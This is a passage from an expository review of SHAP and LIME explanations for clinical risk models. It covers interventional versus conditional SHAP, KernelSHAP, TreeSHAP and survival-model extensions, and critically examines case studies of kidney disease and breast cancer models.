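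Supporters of the conditional version object to the interventional version's use of the impossible patients. *shapr* (2025), which describes software for conditional SHAP, argues that a model's output has little practical relevance for combinations of features that never occurred in its training data. Interventional attributions can therefore mislead when features are strongly dependent. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) cites an argument that only the conditional approach is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. According to *InstaSHAP* (2025), interventional attributions overemphasize the model's algebraic form.

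The toy population illustrates this last objection. Suppose another model uses only diabetes, predicting 50% for people who have it and 5% for everyone else. In the half-and-half population, it gives every person the same risk as the original model. Interventional SHAP now gives all 22.5 points to diabetes and none to the kidney findings, whereas conditional SHAP still gives 7.5 to each feature. Supporters of the interventional version think the attributions should change because the two models work differently, while supporters of the conditional version object that the models' predictions differ only for combinations of features that no one in the population has.

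Conditional SHAP is also much harder to calculate. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019), by Sundararajan and Najmi, shows that it is highly sensitive to sparse data. A dataset may contain only one person with a creatinine of exactly 1.37, so conditioning on that value leaves only that patient's prediction. If every one of the patient's measurements is unique in this way, every feature gets an equal share, however the model works. Researchers therefore estimate how the features vary together, for example by assuming a normal distribution or training a neural network. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses large models pre-trained on tables of data for this. These estimates introduce errors that the plot does not show.

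Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that interventional and conditional SHAP suit different purposes. They trained a linear model on 25,535 people from a US health survey to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. The model did not use body mass index, so interventional SHAP gave it zero. Conditional SHAP gave it a share of the prediction because it correlates with features the model does use, and those features' shares shrank as a result. They see this as useful for detecting bias, since a model can depend indirectly on a sensitive feature that its developers left out.

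The same property can also conceal bias. Ter-Minassian and colleagues consider a model that recommends surgery only for men, in a population where men are more often eligible for it. Conditional SHAP attributes part of the recommendation to eligibility, which the model ignores, so the model looks fairer than it is.

Chen and colleagues then tested the two versions on tasks they considered typical of each purpose. For the interventional version, they used a logistic regression that predicts whether borrowers will default on a loan. They ranked each applicant's features by attribution and replaced up to ten of them, one at a time, with the average value. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This result was close to guaranteed, because in a logistic regression the interventional attribution is by definition the change in log-odds from replacing a feature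 with its average, which the test also measured.

Their test of the conditional version is more informative. They took real gene measurements from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They then fitted a lasso, a form of regression that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional SHAP. But replacing the lasso with an elastic net, which spreads weight over correlated features, made interventional SHAP about as successful. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours. For finding genes, the choice of model can matter as much as the choice of value function.

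Models can divide weight among correlated inputs in different ways with little loss of accuracy. Salih and colleagues compared four heart-attack models using ten features, most of which were correlated. SHAP ranked body mass index last in two models, seventh in another and third in the fourth.

Ter-Minassian and colleagues think it is too simple to call interventional attributions "true to the model" and conditional attributions "true to the data". Interventional attributions also depend on the reference data, as the cholesterol example shows. Conditional attributions still explain the model's output, so they will not be true to the data if the model has learned the wrong relationship. Ter-Minassian and colleagues recommend choosing a method to fit the clinical question. Interventional SHAP is suited to checking whether a model uses a patient's sex directly. They prefer causal versions of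 SHAP for justifying a treatment decision, but these depend on an assumed diagram of causes.

The interventional version seems better for a clinician who wants to know which features a model used, because it never credits a feature the model ignores. The objection that it evaluates the model on impossible patients remains serious when two inputs are almost duplicates, such as creatinine and eGFR. Sarpong and Commey do not favor either version, but they ask authors to state their value function and reference data, because the attributions have no definite meaning without them.

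### KernelSHAP

The Shapley formula requires evaluating the value function on every set of features, and each extra feature doubles the number of sets. There are 4,096 sets for 12 features and more than a billion for 30. Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose method, KernelSHAP, therefore samples some of the sets and estimates the attributions by regression.

KernelSHAP fits a linear surrogate, as LIME does. Each row of the regression is a set of features, coded 1 for each feature in the set and 0 for each feature outside it, and the outcome is the value function for that set. Lundberg and Lee proved that the surrogate's coefficients are the Shapley values if a set of size s gets the weight

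(M − 1) / [C(M, s) · s · (M − s)]

where C(M, s) is the number of sets of that size. The empty set and the full set get infinite weight, which forces the surrogate to match the baseline and the patient's prediction exactly.

With the healthy reference patient, the toy regression can be done by hand. Diabetes has no effect, so we can leave it out. The surrogate must start at 5% and reach 50%, so the coefficients for low eGFR and albuminuria must add up to 45 points. Low eGFR alone adds 15 points and albuminuria alone adds 10, which leaves 20. The regression weights these two cases equally, so the best fit splits the 20 points evenly, giving coefficients of 25 for low eGFR and 20 for albuminuria. LIME with equal weights gave the same coefficients in this example, but its surrogate started at 0% and reached only 45%. With three or more interacting features, the coefficients would usually differ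 too.

SHAP is also not local in LIME's sense. With ten features, a set of one or nine features gets 70 times the weight of a set of five, so a synthetic patient who shares only one feature with the real patient counts as much as one who shares nine.

Sampling the sets makes the results vary from run to run. Lundberg and Lee repeated each estimate 200 times on two small decision trees and found that KernelSHAP needed fewer runs of the model than an older sampling method to reach the same accuracy. Patel cites a later analysis by Covert and Lee that found the variance too large to ignore at practical sample sizes. In Patel's experiment on census data with 12 features, each explanation used 1,500 sampled sets and 40 reference people, for a total of 60,000 predictions, and took about 2.5 seconds. LIME's results varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much between repeats.

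A small sample is easy to overlook because Lundberg and Lee's method imposes the correct total before it estimates the shares, so even very noisy attributions can sum to the prediction. Repeating the calculation with another random seed is a better check than the sum. Patel also notes that the software selects among the features by default and can set some attributions to exactly zero, so a zero in a KernelSHAP plot does not prove that the model ignores the feature.

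### TreeSHAP

Most of the risk models that researchers explain with SHAP consist of trees, which allow a much faster calculation. TreeSHAP, introduced by Lundberg and colleagues, goes down each tree once and tracks what share of all possible feature sets would reach each leaf. The work grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth, instead of doubling with each feature. For one of their models, with 333 features and 2,300 trees of depth 5, TreeSHAP needs on the order of two million steps to explain a prediction, while the original formula would involve 2³³³ feature sets. They estimated that general-purpose methods would take almost two days to explain the dataset and more than three years to calculate the interaction values.

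Lundberg and colleagues call TreeSHAP's results exact, meaning they contain no noise from sampling feature sets. But they are exact only for a particular value function, and TreeSHAP offers two. The interventional version compares the patient with each reference patient and averages the results. The path-dependent version needs no reference data because it uses the counts of training patients stored in the tree. It follows the patient's branch when the tree splits on a known feature. If the feature is unknown, it follows both branches, weighting each by the number of training patients who took it.

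Path-dependent SHAP differs from both interventional and conditional SHAP, and its results can depend on how the tree is arranged. Suppose the toy model is a tree that splits first on low eGFR and then on albuminuria, with patient counts from the half-and-half population. If only low eGFR is known, the calculation follows the low-eGFR branch, where every training patient has albuminuria, and gives 50%. If only albuminuria is known, it follows both branches at the first split and gives 32.5%. The attributions are 20 points for low eGFR, 2.5 for albuminuria and 0 for diabetes.

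Now suppose the tree splits on albuminuria first. Every possible patient gets the same prediction as before, but low eGFR now gets 3.75 points and albuminuria 18.75. Interventional SHAP gives 12.5 and 10 for both trees. A real tree would have at least a few training patients in every leaf, but that would change these figures only slightly. In a model with thousands of trees, the order of splits varies, which should even out some of the effect.

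According to the SHAP documentation, TreeSHAP since version 0.47 defaults to the interventional version if the user supplies reference data and to the path-dependent version otherwise. If a paper reports only "TreeSHAP values", readers therefore can't tell which version it used. The package also has a faster "approximate" option that considers only one order of features, but the documentation warns that this option gives too much weight to splits low in the tree.

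Lundberg and colleagues found that TreeSHAP did better than other methods across 21 measures of explanation quality. Many of these measures are based on how the model's output changes when some features are hidden, so they too depend on how the hidden values are filled in. Lundberg and colleagues acknowledge that filling them in realistically favours methods that give credit to correlated features. Such a benchmark therefore can't show which value function is right.

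### Log-odds and percentage points

SHAP attributions have the same units as the model output they explain. For a random forest from the scikit-learn package, this output is normally a probability, so the attributions are in percentage points. For XGBoost and LightGBM, two popular packages for boosted trees, the default is log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. SurvSHAP(t), an extension for survival models, gives attributions that change over time.

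An attribution of +0.7 in log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2, so its effect on the risk is not a fixed 0.7 percentage points or 70% but depends on the starting risk. It raises a risk of 5% to about 9.6% and a risk of 50% to about 67%. The same bar on a plot can therefore represent an increase of less than 5 percentage points for one patient and nearly 17 for another.

The scale also affects whether features appear to interact. In the toy model, going from 5% to 50% raises the log-odds by 2.94. Low eGFR alone adds 1.56 and albuminuria alone adds 1.21, which leaves only 0.18 for the joint effect. In percentage points, the joint effect was 20 of the total 45. Researchers might therefore reasonably report a strong interaction in percentage points but hardly any in log-odds for the same model.

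The baseline also differs between the risk and log-odds scales. In the half-and-half population, the average risk is 27.5%, but the average log-odds is −1.47, which converts to a risk of 18.7%. Converting the starting point of a log-odds plot into a percentage therefore does not generally give the average risk in the reference data.

The SHAP package can explain tree models directly in probabilities, but only with the interventional version. Someone who runs it on an XGBoost model with the default settings and no reference data gets path-dependent attributions in log-odds.

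## Case studies of kidney disease models

Kidney disease is a good field for judging published attributions because doctors already know much of what predicts it and several research groups have explained models of the same patients. In *Interpretable machine learning for chronic kidney disease prediction*, Chouit, Rachdi and colleagues (2026) trained XGBoost boosted-tree models on two public datasets and explained them with both SHAP and LIME. The first dataset covers 491 patients at Tawam Hospital in the United Arab Emirates who had cardiovascular disease or a high risk of it. Over the following years, 56 of them developed chronic kidney disease of stages 3 to 5, a moderate to severe loss of kidney function. The second covers 400 patients from the UCI Machine Learning Repository, 250 of whom already had the disease.

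In the hospital model, SHAP ranked eGFR at the first visit highest, followed by HbA1c (a blood test of average blood sugar over recent months) and cholesterol. In the UCI model, the leading features were urine specific gravity, haemoglobin and creatinine. Chouit and colleagues note that these rankings fit medical knowledge and that LIME picks out the same features as SHAP, and they take both as evidence that the models are reliable. There are reasons to doubt this, including some in their own results.

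### When a feature defines the outcome

The hospital data come from *Chronic kidney disease in patients at high risk of cardiovascular disease* (Al-Shamsi, Regmi and Govender, 2018), which excluded 48 patients whose eGFR was already below 60 and followed the rest for an average of 8.6 years. Patients were counted as having developed kidney disease once their eGFR had stayed below 60 for at least three months. A patient who starts at 65 reaches that threshold after losing just over 5 points, while one who starts at 110 must lose more than 50. We should therefore expect eGFR to rank near the top of the feature attributions.

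eGFR is still a proper feature, because the hospital recorded it at the start of follow-up and a doctor making a prediction would have it. It also leaves much of the outcome undetermined, since *A Machine Learning Analysis of Health Records of Patients* (Chicco, Lovejoy and Oneto, 2021) studied the same 491 people and found a correlation of only −0.36 between first eGFR and the outcome. But a high rank for eGFR is at most a sign that the model has learned something sensible, and a kidney specialist would learn nothing new from it. *Predictors of chronic kidney disease survival in type 2 diabetes* followed patients in the same country for 12 years and, using standard survival statistics, also found that eGFR and creatinine at the start were important predictors.

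Laboratories calculate eGFR from creatinine, age and sex, so these features overlap with the outcome too. By the formula that Al-Shamsi and colleagues used, a 60-year-old man with a creatinine of 110 µmol/L, which is within their laboratory's normal range, has an eGFR of about 63. If his creatinine is the same seven years later, his eGFR is just under 60 and he meets the definition of stage 3 disease. Some of the predictive value of age in this dataset therefore comes from the formula.

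*Investigation on explainable machine learning models to predict chronic kidney diseases* (Ghosh and Khandoker, 2024) also explains an XGBoost model of these 491 patients. SHAP ranked creatinine first, then HbA1c and age. The paper's table of patient characteristics does not include eGFR, which probably accounts for most of the difference between the two papers' rankings. A model that has eGFR can get from it much of the information that creatinine and age would otherwise supply. The two papers would give a reader different impressions of how much age matters in the same patients.

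The formula may also explain why being female raised the predicted risk of both patients whom Ghosh and Khandoker used as examples, even though women in this cohort developed the disease less often than men (20 of 241, against 36 of 250). At age 60 and a creatinine of 90, the formula gives a woman an eGFR of about 60 and a man about 80. Women therefore start much closer to the threshold than men with the same creatinine, and a model without eGFR has to use sex to correct for this. The attribution may well describe the model correctly, but readers could easily mistake it for evidence that women are at higher risk.

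Cholesterol is third in the ranking by Chouit and colleagues, who treat it as part of the patients' cardiovascular risk profile. But in the table by Ghosh and Khandoker, patients who later developed kidney disease started with lower cholesterol than the others (4.54 against 5.03 mmol/L), and 79% of them took drugs for their blood lipids, compared with 52% of the rest. Low cholesterol may therefore mark patients whom doctors were already treating. If the model learned this pattern, lower cholesterol raises the predicted risk, much as asthma lowered it in the model of complications described earlier. A bar chart of mean absolute attributions would not show this, because it omits the direction of each feature's effect.

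Chouit and colleagues nevertheless draw practical advice from the SHAP rankings, such as advising hospitals to emphasise eGFR monitoring and blood sugar control. The advice is reasonable, but it rests on clinical studies of what happens when doctors control blood sugar, and a SHAP ranking adds nothing to that evidence.

The overlap between features and outcome is more serious in the UCI data, because the features and the diagnosis date from the same time. Creatinine is one of the tests doctors use to diagnose the disease. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* found 60 kidney studies that used this dataset, and none of them predicted a later event. A SHAP ranking from such a model shows which findings separate people known to be ill from people known to be well, but it can't identify early warning signs because the dataset has no patients observed before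 they fell ill.

### How good was the explained model?

Only 11% of the hospital patients developed kidney disease, so Chouit and colleagues used SMOTE, a method that creates synthetic patients with the disease by interpolating between real ones. They applied it only to the training data, adding patients until the groups with and without the disease were equal in size. They then explained the XGBoost model trained on the enlarged data. The table compares that model with the alternatives they tested. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for disease, 0 for none), so lower is better.

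| Hospital model | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Same average risk for everyone | 0.5 | 0.101 |
| Logistic regression | 0.887 | 0.076 |
| XGBoost | 0.886 | 0.080 |
| Logistic regression with SMOTE | 0.888 | 0.130 |
| XGBoost with SMOTE (the explained model) | 0.904 | 0.112 |

The explained model ranks patients well, but its predicted risks are less accurate than giving every patient the average risk of 11%. SMOTE is the likely cause. A model trained on equal numbers of ill and healthy patients overestimates how common disease is, so its predicted odds are about 7.8 times too high, the ratio of healthy to ill patients in the real data. A true risk of 10% would then appear as about 46%. SHAP would divide that 46% among the features and would not show that it was wrong. Chouit and colleagues report the loss of calibration and recommend correcting the probabilities afterwards, but they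 explained the uncorrected model.

SMOTE raised the model's sensitivity, the share of future cases that it flagged, from 26% to 61%. Lowering the cut-off for calling a patient high-risk would also have raised sensitivity, without adding invented patients or distorting the predicted risks. The model's accuracy of 88.4% doesn't support its use either, because predicting that nobody will develop kidney disease would be right for 435 of the 491 patients, or 88.6%.

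Even these figures need caution, because they are not all raw results. Chouit and colleagues capped accuracy and AUC at 0.95 because they considered higher values unrealistic, and added random noise where results varied very little between test groups. Some of the published numbers are inconsistent, possibly because of these changes. The hospital model's sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy patients it classed correctly) imply an accuracy of about 90.9%, but the reported accuracy is 88.4%. For the UCI model, they report an accuracy of 94.6% and a Brier score of 0.010. With a cut-off of 50%, each misclassified patient adds at least 0.25 to the sum of squared errors, so misclassifying 5.4% of patients would give a Brier score of at least 0.0135, higher than the one reported.

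Ghosh and Khandoker report a much higher AUC for the hospital patients, 0.969, but it probably comes from an easier test. For most of their models, accuracy is almost exactly midway between sensitivity and specificity, as expected if half the test patients had the disease. Only 11% of the real patients developed it, so the test data seem to have included synthetic patients. If Ghosh and Khandoker created these before splitting the data into training and test sets, some test patients were blends of patients the model had trained on.

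With 56 events and noise added to some results, the gap in AUC between XGBoost (0.904) and logistic regression (0.888) is too small to be good evidence that XGBoost is better. Without SMOTE there is no gap, and logistic regression has the best Brier score in the table. A hospital that wanted a transparent model could have used that one and read its coefficients. For the UCI data, Chouit and colleagues selected XGBoost settings that give 20 trees with a single split each. This model has no interactions on the log-odds scale and could be printed in full as a list of 20 rules, so it's hard to see why it needed a post hoc explanation.

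### Follow-up time as a hidden clue

The hospital dataset also records how long each patient was observed. Al-Shamsi and colleagues measured this time up to the diagnosis of kidney disease or the last visit, whichever came first, so a short time often means an early diagnosis. The observation time is unknown at the first visit, and a model that uses it is partly relying on the outcome it is supposed to predict.

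Chouit and colleagues list follow-up duration among the clinical measurements and don't say that they removed it before training. It isn't one of the three leading features they report, which suggests that either they left it out or the model made little use of it. Without a list of the features in the final model, a reader can't tell whether the attributions describe a usable forecast.

Chicco and colleagues trained random forests on the same patients with and without the year of diagnosis or last visit, and ranked the features by how much accuracy fell when they shuffled each one. The top features were age, eGFR and creatinine without the year, but hypertension, smoking and diabetes with it. Performance hardly changed, with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for chance, going from 0.469 to 0.499. The study used permutation importance rather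 than SHAP, but the same problem applies to any method that describes the model faithfully, because including the year changes the model. A doctor shown the second list could reasonably conclude that smoking matters more than kidney function, and could not tell from the list that including the year had changed the ranking.

### Does agreement between SHAP and LIME validate a model?

Chouit and colleagues write that the convergence of SHAP and LIME "confirms model reliability", but they compare only one LIME explanation per dataset with the SHAP ranking for all patients. For a UCI patient with kidney disease, LIME ranked low specific gravity first and low haemoglobin second. For a hospital patient without it, LIME ranked an eGFR above 101.63 first, and a low HbA1c and a normal creatinine also counted against disease. Two patients are too few to establish what the paper calls perfect alignment,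 particularly when one feature is so strong that almost any method would rank it first. The hospital explanation also treats creatinine as separate evidence, although eGFR is calculated from it.

Even if SHAP and LIME had agreed for all 891 patients, this would not have shown that the model was right, because neither method uses the patients' actual outcomes. If a model has learned something false, two accurate explanations of it will both include the error. SHAP and LIME agree about the hospital model, for example, yet its predicted risks are worse than assigning every patient the same risk. They would probably have agreed about follow-up time as well if it had been a strong feature.

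Agreement between SHAP and LIME still makes it less likely that a ranking is an accident of LIME's kernel width or of too few synthetic patients. Disagreement is a useful warning, as with the heart disease patient described earlier. But the two methods are less independent than you might expect from their different origins. Both can evaluate the model on patients who could not exist, so they can both be wrong at the same time.

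SHAP and LIME plots for the same patient sometimes correspond to different predicted risks. Ghosh and Khandoker give one patient's predicted risk as 78% when they present the SHAP plot and 86% when they present the LIME plot. They do not explain the difference, and comparing the attributions makes little sense without an explanation.

A model's reliability should be tested on patients it has never seen, preferably at another hospital. Chouit and colleagues could not test either model on the other dataset because the features differ too much, and they name external validation as a priority for future work. For now, the best evidence on reliability in their paper is the calibration analysis, which is unfavourable for the hospital model.

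### Explaining a logistic regression

A model published in November 2026 predicts death within 28 days for patients with sepsis-related kidney injury who have just started renal replacement therapy, meaning dialysis or a similar treatment. Researchers at Wuxi People's Hospital in China trained it on 1,112 intensive-care patients from the American MIMIC-IV database and tested it on another 477 from the same database and 213 from their own hospital. The AUC was 0.839 in the first test and 0.817 in the second. This is much stronger evidence than Chouit and colleagues had. The researchers intend the model for discussing a patient's outlook and say it should not guide whether or when to start treatment.

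The final model is a logistic regression with 19 features, although the researchers also tried ten machine-learning models. Because logistic regression is linear in log-odds, its coefficients and the features' averages already contain everything in an interventional SHAP plot. SHAP can still be a convenient way to display them for one patient. The researchers also added up the attributions by organ system and found the largest contributions from the kidneys, the circulation and general severity of illness. Summing them is legitimate, but the totals depend on how many features represent each system and on which system a shared feature is assigned to.

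The strongest reported interaction is between the kidneys and the circulation. The interactions come from TreeSHAP, which works only on tree-based models, so they must describe a different model from the logistic regression in the published calculator. They may be real, but a doctor who read about them and used the calculator could wrongly assume they affected the patient's score.

One part of the study tests whether attributions can improve a prediction. SOFA, a standard severity score, adds up points for six organ systems with equal weight. When the researchers reweighted it using SHAP, the AUC for death rose from 0.636 to 0.648. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.072) and, even if real, is very small compared with the full model's lead over SOFA. This isn't surprising, because attributions measure how much a model's output moves and are not designed as scoring weights.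 Fitting a regression to the six organ scores would be a more direct way to find good weights.

### Finding faults and differences between hospitals

The most persuasive uses of SHAP in this area come from the 2020 journal version of the paper that introduced TreeSHAP, in which Lundberg and colleagues applied the method to kidney disease and hospital monitoring. Their kidney model used data on 3,939 people with chronic kidney disease to predict who would reach kidney failure within four years. SHAP interaction values showed that a high white blood cell count raised the predicted risk more in patients who also had high blood urea nitrogen, a waste product that failing kidneys clear poorly. Lundberg and colleagues connected this with the idea that inflammation speeds the loss of kidney function.

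This interaction is closer to a discovery than the finding that eGFR predicts kidney disease, because few people would have predicted it. It is still a pattern in one model of one cohort, and infection, steroid treatment and general frailty could all raise the white cell count in patients who are doing badly. It gives researchers a specific hypothesis, which they would need to test in other cohorts and eventually in a trial of treating the inflammation.

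The monitoring example is stronger because the predictions could be checked. The model predicted how long hospital procedures would take. Once the true durations were known, Lundberg and colleagues used SHAP to explain the model's error in each case, rather than its prediction. A useful feature normally reduces the error. If it suddenly starts to increase the error, something has changed in the data or in the hospital.

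The researchers first introduced a fault deliberately by swapping the labels of two operating rooms partway through the data. The swap was not visible in the model's overall error, but the plot for one of the rooms showed clearly when it began. They then found an unplanned fault, a period of bad predictions caused by a temporary configuration problem in the electronic records. A third plot showed the duration of a heart procedure drifting away from the model's predictions as technology and staffing changed.

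These results hold up well because the question was about the model and its data, which SHAP can address, and because someone could check the records system. However, a few chosen examples don't show how many false alarms a hospital would face if it monitored hundreds of such plots. A plain chart of average error for each operating room might also have caught the swapped labels. The method also needs the true outcome, which is known within hours for a procedure but only after years for kidney failure.

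Song and colleagues (2020) studied why a model trained at one hospital often does worse at another. They built a boosted-tree model to predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, in hospital patients and tested it across six American health systems. The model tended to perform worse outside the original site. They used SHAP to compare how the main risk factors behaved at different sites and concluded that differences in these factors explained the decline. They also derived a measure to predict how well a model would transfer to a new hospital.

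The researchers first established the model's failure by testing it on patients, then used the attributions to help investigate it. This is much safer than inferring reliability from a plausible plot. However, using different reference patients at each hospital can change the attributions even when the model is identical, so one would want to repeat the comparison with common reference data before concluding that the disease differs between hospitals.

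Recent studies have used larger datasets. According to HealthDay's *Machine deep learning models improve prediction of CKD progression* (2025), Yubo Li and Rema Padman of Carnegie Mellon University used medical records and insurance claims for 10,326 patients with chronic kidney disease to predict who would progress to kidney failure. They compared five observation windows and used SHAP to examine the leading predictors. The task is prognostic, and the dataset has more than 20 times as many patients as the Tawam dataset, which should make the model and its feature rankings more stable.

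### Explanations in the wider kidney literature

In the October 2026 review of 169 kidney studies, 122 classified patients' current condition and only 46 clearly predicted something that happened later. Just 17 tested a model at another institution or in another region, and four more used a fully independent cohort. Twelve of the 169 assessed calibration. The reviewers judged the risk of bias in the performance results to be high in 164 studies and unclear in the other five.

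Fewer studies explained their models than the attention to explanations suggests. Of the 16 studies that stated an explanation method, five used SHAP alone and two used it with LIME. The rest relied on other approaches, such as feature importance or inherently simple models. The count may be somewhat low, because the review searched only Scopus and recorded only what papers stated explicitly. It classified six of the seven studies that used SHAP as recognising existing disease. The explanations of such models mostly pointed to creatinine, haemoglobin, blood pressure and other markers that any kidney specialist would expect. The review cautions that a model can produce a sensible ranking by rediscovering the definition of the disease, an objection that also applies to the UCI model above.

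None of the 16 studies fully tested its explanations with clinicians. Two studies elsewhere in the review compared a model's performance with that of doctors or other experts, but neither used an explanation method. The kidney literature therefore contains almost no evidence on whether specialists who see an attribution for eGFR or albuminuria make better decisions than those who see only the predicted risk.

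## Case studies of cancer models

Most of the kidney models predict whether an event will happen, but cancer researchers more often predict the time until an event, such as death after diagnosis or recurrence after surgery. These survival models need their own versions of LIME and SHAP because their output is a curve over time and many patients leave follow-up before the event occurs.

### Survival curves and censoring

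Suppose researchers follow 100 patients for five years. Twenty die, 30 drop out after a year or two, and 50 are alive at the end. Counting the dropouts as survivors gives a five-year mortality of 20%, which is correct only if none of them died in that time. Excluding them gives 29% (20 of 70), but ignores the time they are known to have survived. These 30 patients are censored, meaning the researchers know only that they were alive at last contact. Survival models avoid both errors by counting each patient for as long as the follow-up lasted.

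The survival function S(t) is the probability that the event has not happened by time t. The hazard h(t) is the rate at which the event occurs at time t among patients who have not yet had it. Adding up the hazard from the start to time t gives the cumulative hazard H(t), and

S(t) = exp(−H(t))

With a constant hazard of 0.1 per year, for example, H is 0.5 after five years and survival is 61%.

The standard survival model in cancer research is Cox regression:

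h(t | x) = h₀(t) · exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

In a Cox model, all patients share the baseline hazard h₀(t), and each patient's features multiply it by a fixed amount. With a coefficient of 0.69, each additional unit of the feature doubles the hazard, in the tenth year as in the first month. This is the proportional hazards assumption, and it is often wrong. An operation may raise the risk of death for a few weeks and lower it for years afterwards. A random survival forest, which averages the curves from many decision trees, can represent such a pattern, but it has no coefficients to read. Ordinary SHAP can explain a single number taken from the curve, such as survival at five years, but this leaves out the rest of the curve.

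### SurvLIME

Kovalev, Utkin and Kasimov (2020), in *SurvLIME*, adapted LIME by using a Cox model as the surrogate. The method estimates the baseline hazard from the training data and generates synthetic patients close to the real one (1,000 in their experiments). It then runs the complex model on each of them to get a cumulative hazard curve, and looks for the Cox coefficients b that best reproduce these curves:

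minimise over b: Σₖ wₖ Σⱼ [ln H(tⱼ | xₖ) − ln H₀(tⱼ) − b·xₖ]² (tⱼ₊₁ − tⱼ)

The outer sum runs over the synthetic patients xₖ, with similarity weights wₖ as in LIME. The inner sum runs over the event times tⱼ in the training data, so the surrogate has to match the whole curve. Taking logarithms makes the problem easy to solve, but matching the logarithms is not quite the same as matching the curves, so the full method adds a correction.

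Kovalev and colleagues tested SurvLIME on simulated patients by having it explain a Cox model whose coefficients they knew. SurvLIME recovered those coefficients closely. They then trained one Cox model on a mixture of two groups in which different features mattered. SurvLIME's coefficients matched the trained model's, but the model itself was wrong about both groups because its coefficients differed from those used to generate either group's data. When they trained random survival forests on only 10 to 40 patients, the features identified as important changed with every training set.

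SurvLIME gives each feature one coefficient for all times, so it can't show an effect that changes over time. *SurvBeX* (2023) points out that the proportional hazards assumption can fail even among very similar patients, which makes SurvLIME's Cox surrogate inaccurate. SurvBeX replaces the Cox model with the Beran estimator, which does not assume proportional hazards. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2024) notes that SurvLIME also depends on the Cox model itself being interpretable. Doctors used to hazard ratios may find it so, but patients probably won't.

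### SurvSHAP(t)

Krzyziński, Baniecki and colleagues (2022), in *SurvSHAP(t)*, instead calculate a separate SHAP value for each feature at each time. For feature d at time t, the attribution is

φₜ(d) = average over all orders of [eₜ(features before d, and d) − eₜ(features before d)]

where eₜ is the expected survival probability at time t when only those features are known. The paper writes this as a conditional expectation, so the choice between interventional and conditional SHAP arises here too. At every time the attributions add up to the patient's curve:

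S(t | x) = baseline(t) + Σ φₜ(d)

Suppose a model's average predicted survival is 90% at one year and 60% at five. For a patient who has just had major surgery, it predicts 84% and 68%. The attributions might be −8 points at one year and +12 at five for surgery, and +2 and −4 for age. A positive attribution here means higher predicted survival, but in most risk models it means higher risk.

To rank features, Krzyziński and colleagues add up the size of each attribution over the whole period, ignoring its sign:

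ψ(d) = ∫ |φₜ(d)| dt

A bar chart of these totals would show that surgery matters to the model, but it would hide the change from harm to benefit.

They tested the method on 1,000 simulated patients with a feature that multiplies the hazard by exp(−0.9 + 0.1t + 0.9 ln t). The feature cuts the hazard by more than half at time 1, has no effect at about time 2.1, and almost triples the hazard at time 5. In a random survival forest, the feature's attribution was correctly positive at first and negative later. The attribution changes sign later than the effect on the hazard does, because a survival curve reflects all the hazard up to that time. A Cox model cannot represent this change, so the attribution kept the same sign throughout.

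To measure this, they counted the patients for whom a feature's attribution was positive for more than 5% of the period and negative for more than 5%. In the forest, 95% of patients met this criterion for the changing feature, but 48% also met it for a feature that was essentially random noise, presumably because its attributions hovered around zero. A change of sign is therefore only worth interpreting if the attributions before and after it are large.

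A growing attribution is also easy to misread, because it can grow even when the feature's hazard ratio is constant. Every survival curve starts at 100%, so all attributions start at zero. If a feature doubles the hazard at all times, it lowers survival by 1 point when survival would otherwise be 99%, by 9 points when it would be 90%, and by 25 points when it would be 50%. Krzyziński and colleagues applied SurvSHAP(t) to a forest trained on 299 heart failure patients in Pakistan and concluded that, for one patient, ejection fraction (the share of blood the heart pumps out with each beat) became more important over time. That may be true, but the attribution would probably have grown anyway. They also divide each attribution by the total size of all attributions at that time, which is a better way to judge whether a feature became more important.

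In simulations where the correct feature ranking was known, SurvSHAP(t) matched it more closely than SurvLIME did. The average rank correlations on two datasets were 0.92 and 0.75 for SurvSHAP(t), compared with 0.76 and 0.45 for SurvLIME. In the heart failure data, SurvLIME most often ranked blood sodium first for the Cox model, although shuffling sodium affected that model's accuracy less than shuffling most other features did. SurvSHAP(t) is slower, however, because it repeats an already slow calculation at many time points.

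### Breast cancer survival in the Netherlands

*Explainable machine learning can outperform Cox regression predictions and provide insights* (Moncada-Torres, van Maaren and colleagues, 2021) was an early large application of SHAP to cancer survival. It used Dutch cancer registry data on 36,658 women diagnosed between 2005 and 2008 who had surgery for breast cancer that had not spread to distant organs. Moncada-Torres and colleagues used XGBoost, which they described as largely unexplored for survival analysis at the time, with nine features. They explained its risk score with ordinary SHAP, so each feature has one attribution, on the log scale of relative risk, and no time dimension.

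XGBoost had a C-index of 0.73, against about 0.63 for Cox regression. SHAP ranked age, stage and tumour size as the most important features in both models, but the shapes of their effects differed. Predicted risk rose steadily with tumour size in the Cox model, whereas in XGBoost it rose up to about 45 mm and then levelled off. Having no cancerous lymph nodes lowered the XGBoost score, and having one or more raised it. Among women under about 60, those with early-stage cancer had a lower predicted risk than those with later stages, but the difference was much smaller among older women.

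Moncada-Torres and colleagues attribute XGBoost's advantage at least partly to such curves and interactions. Their random survival forests cast doubt on this explanation, because they can also represent curves and interactions but did no better than Cox regression. The forests may have been poorly tuned, but then tuning could also explain part of XGBoost's lead. They could have tested the explanation directly by adding the tumour-size plateau and the interaction between age and stage to the Cox model and checking how much the gap shrank. They decided against extending the Cox model because they considered it laborious and likely to overfit. With nine features and more than 36,000 patients, the risk of overfitting from a few extra terms seems small.

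The SHAP findings on age are also less informative than they look. In the paper's SHAP analysis, age switches from lowering to raising the predicted risk at 58 in the Cox model and at 65 in XGBoost. But in a linear model, the attribution for age is always zero at the average age of the reference patients, and the average age in this cohort was 60. The Cox model's turning point therefore reflects the ages of the patients in the data rather than a property of the disease.

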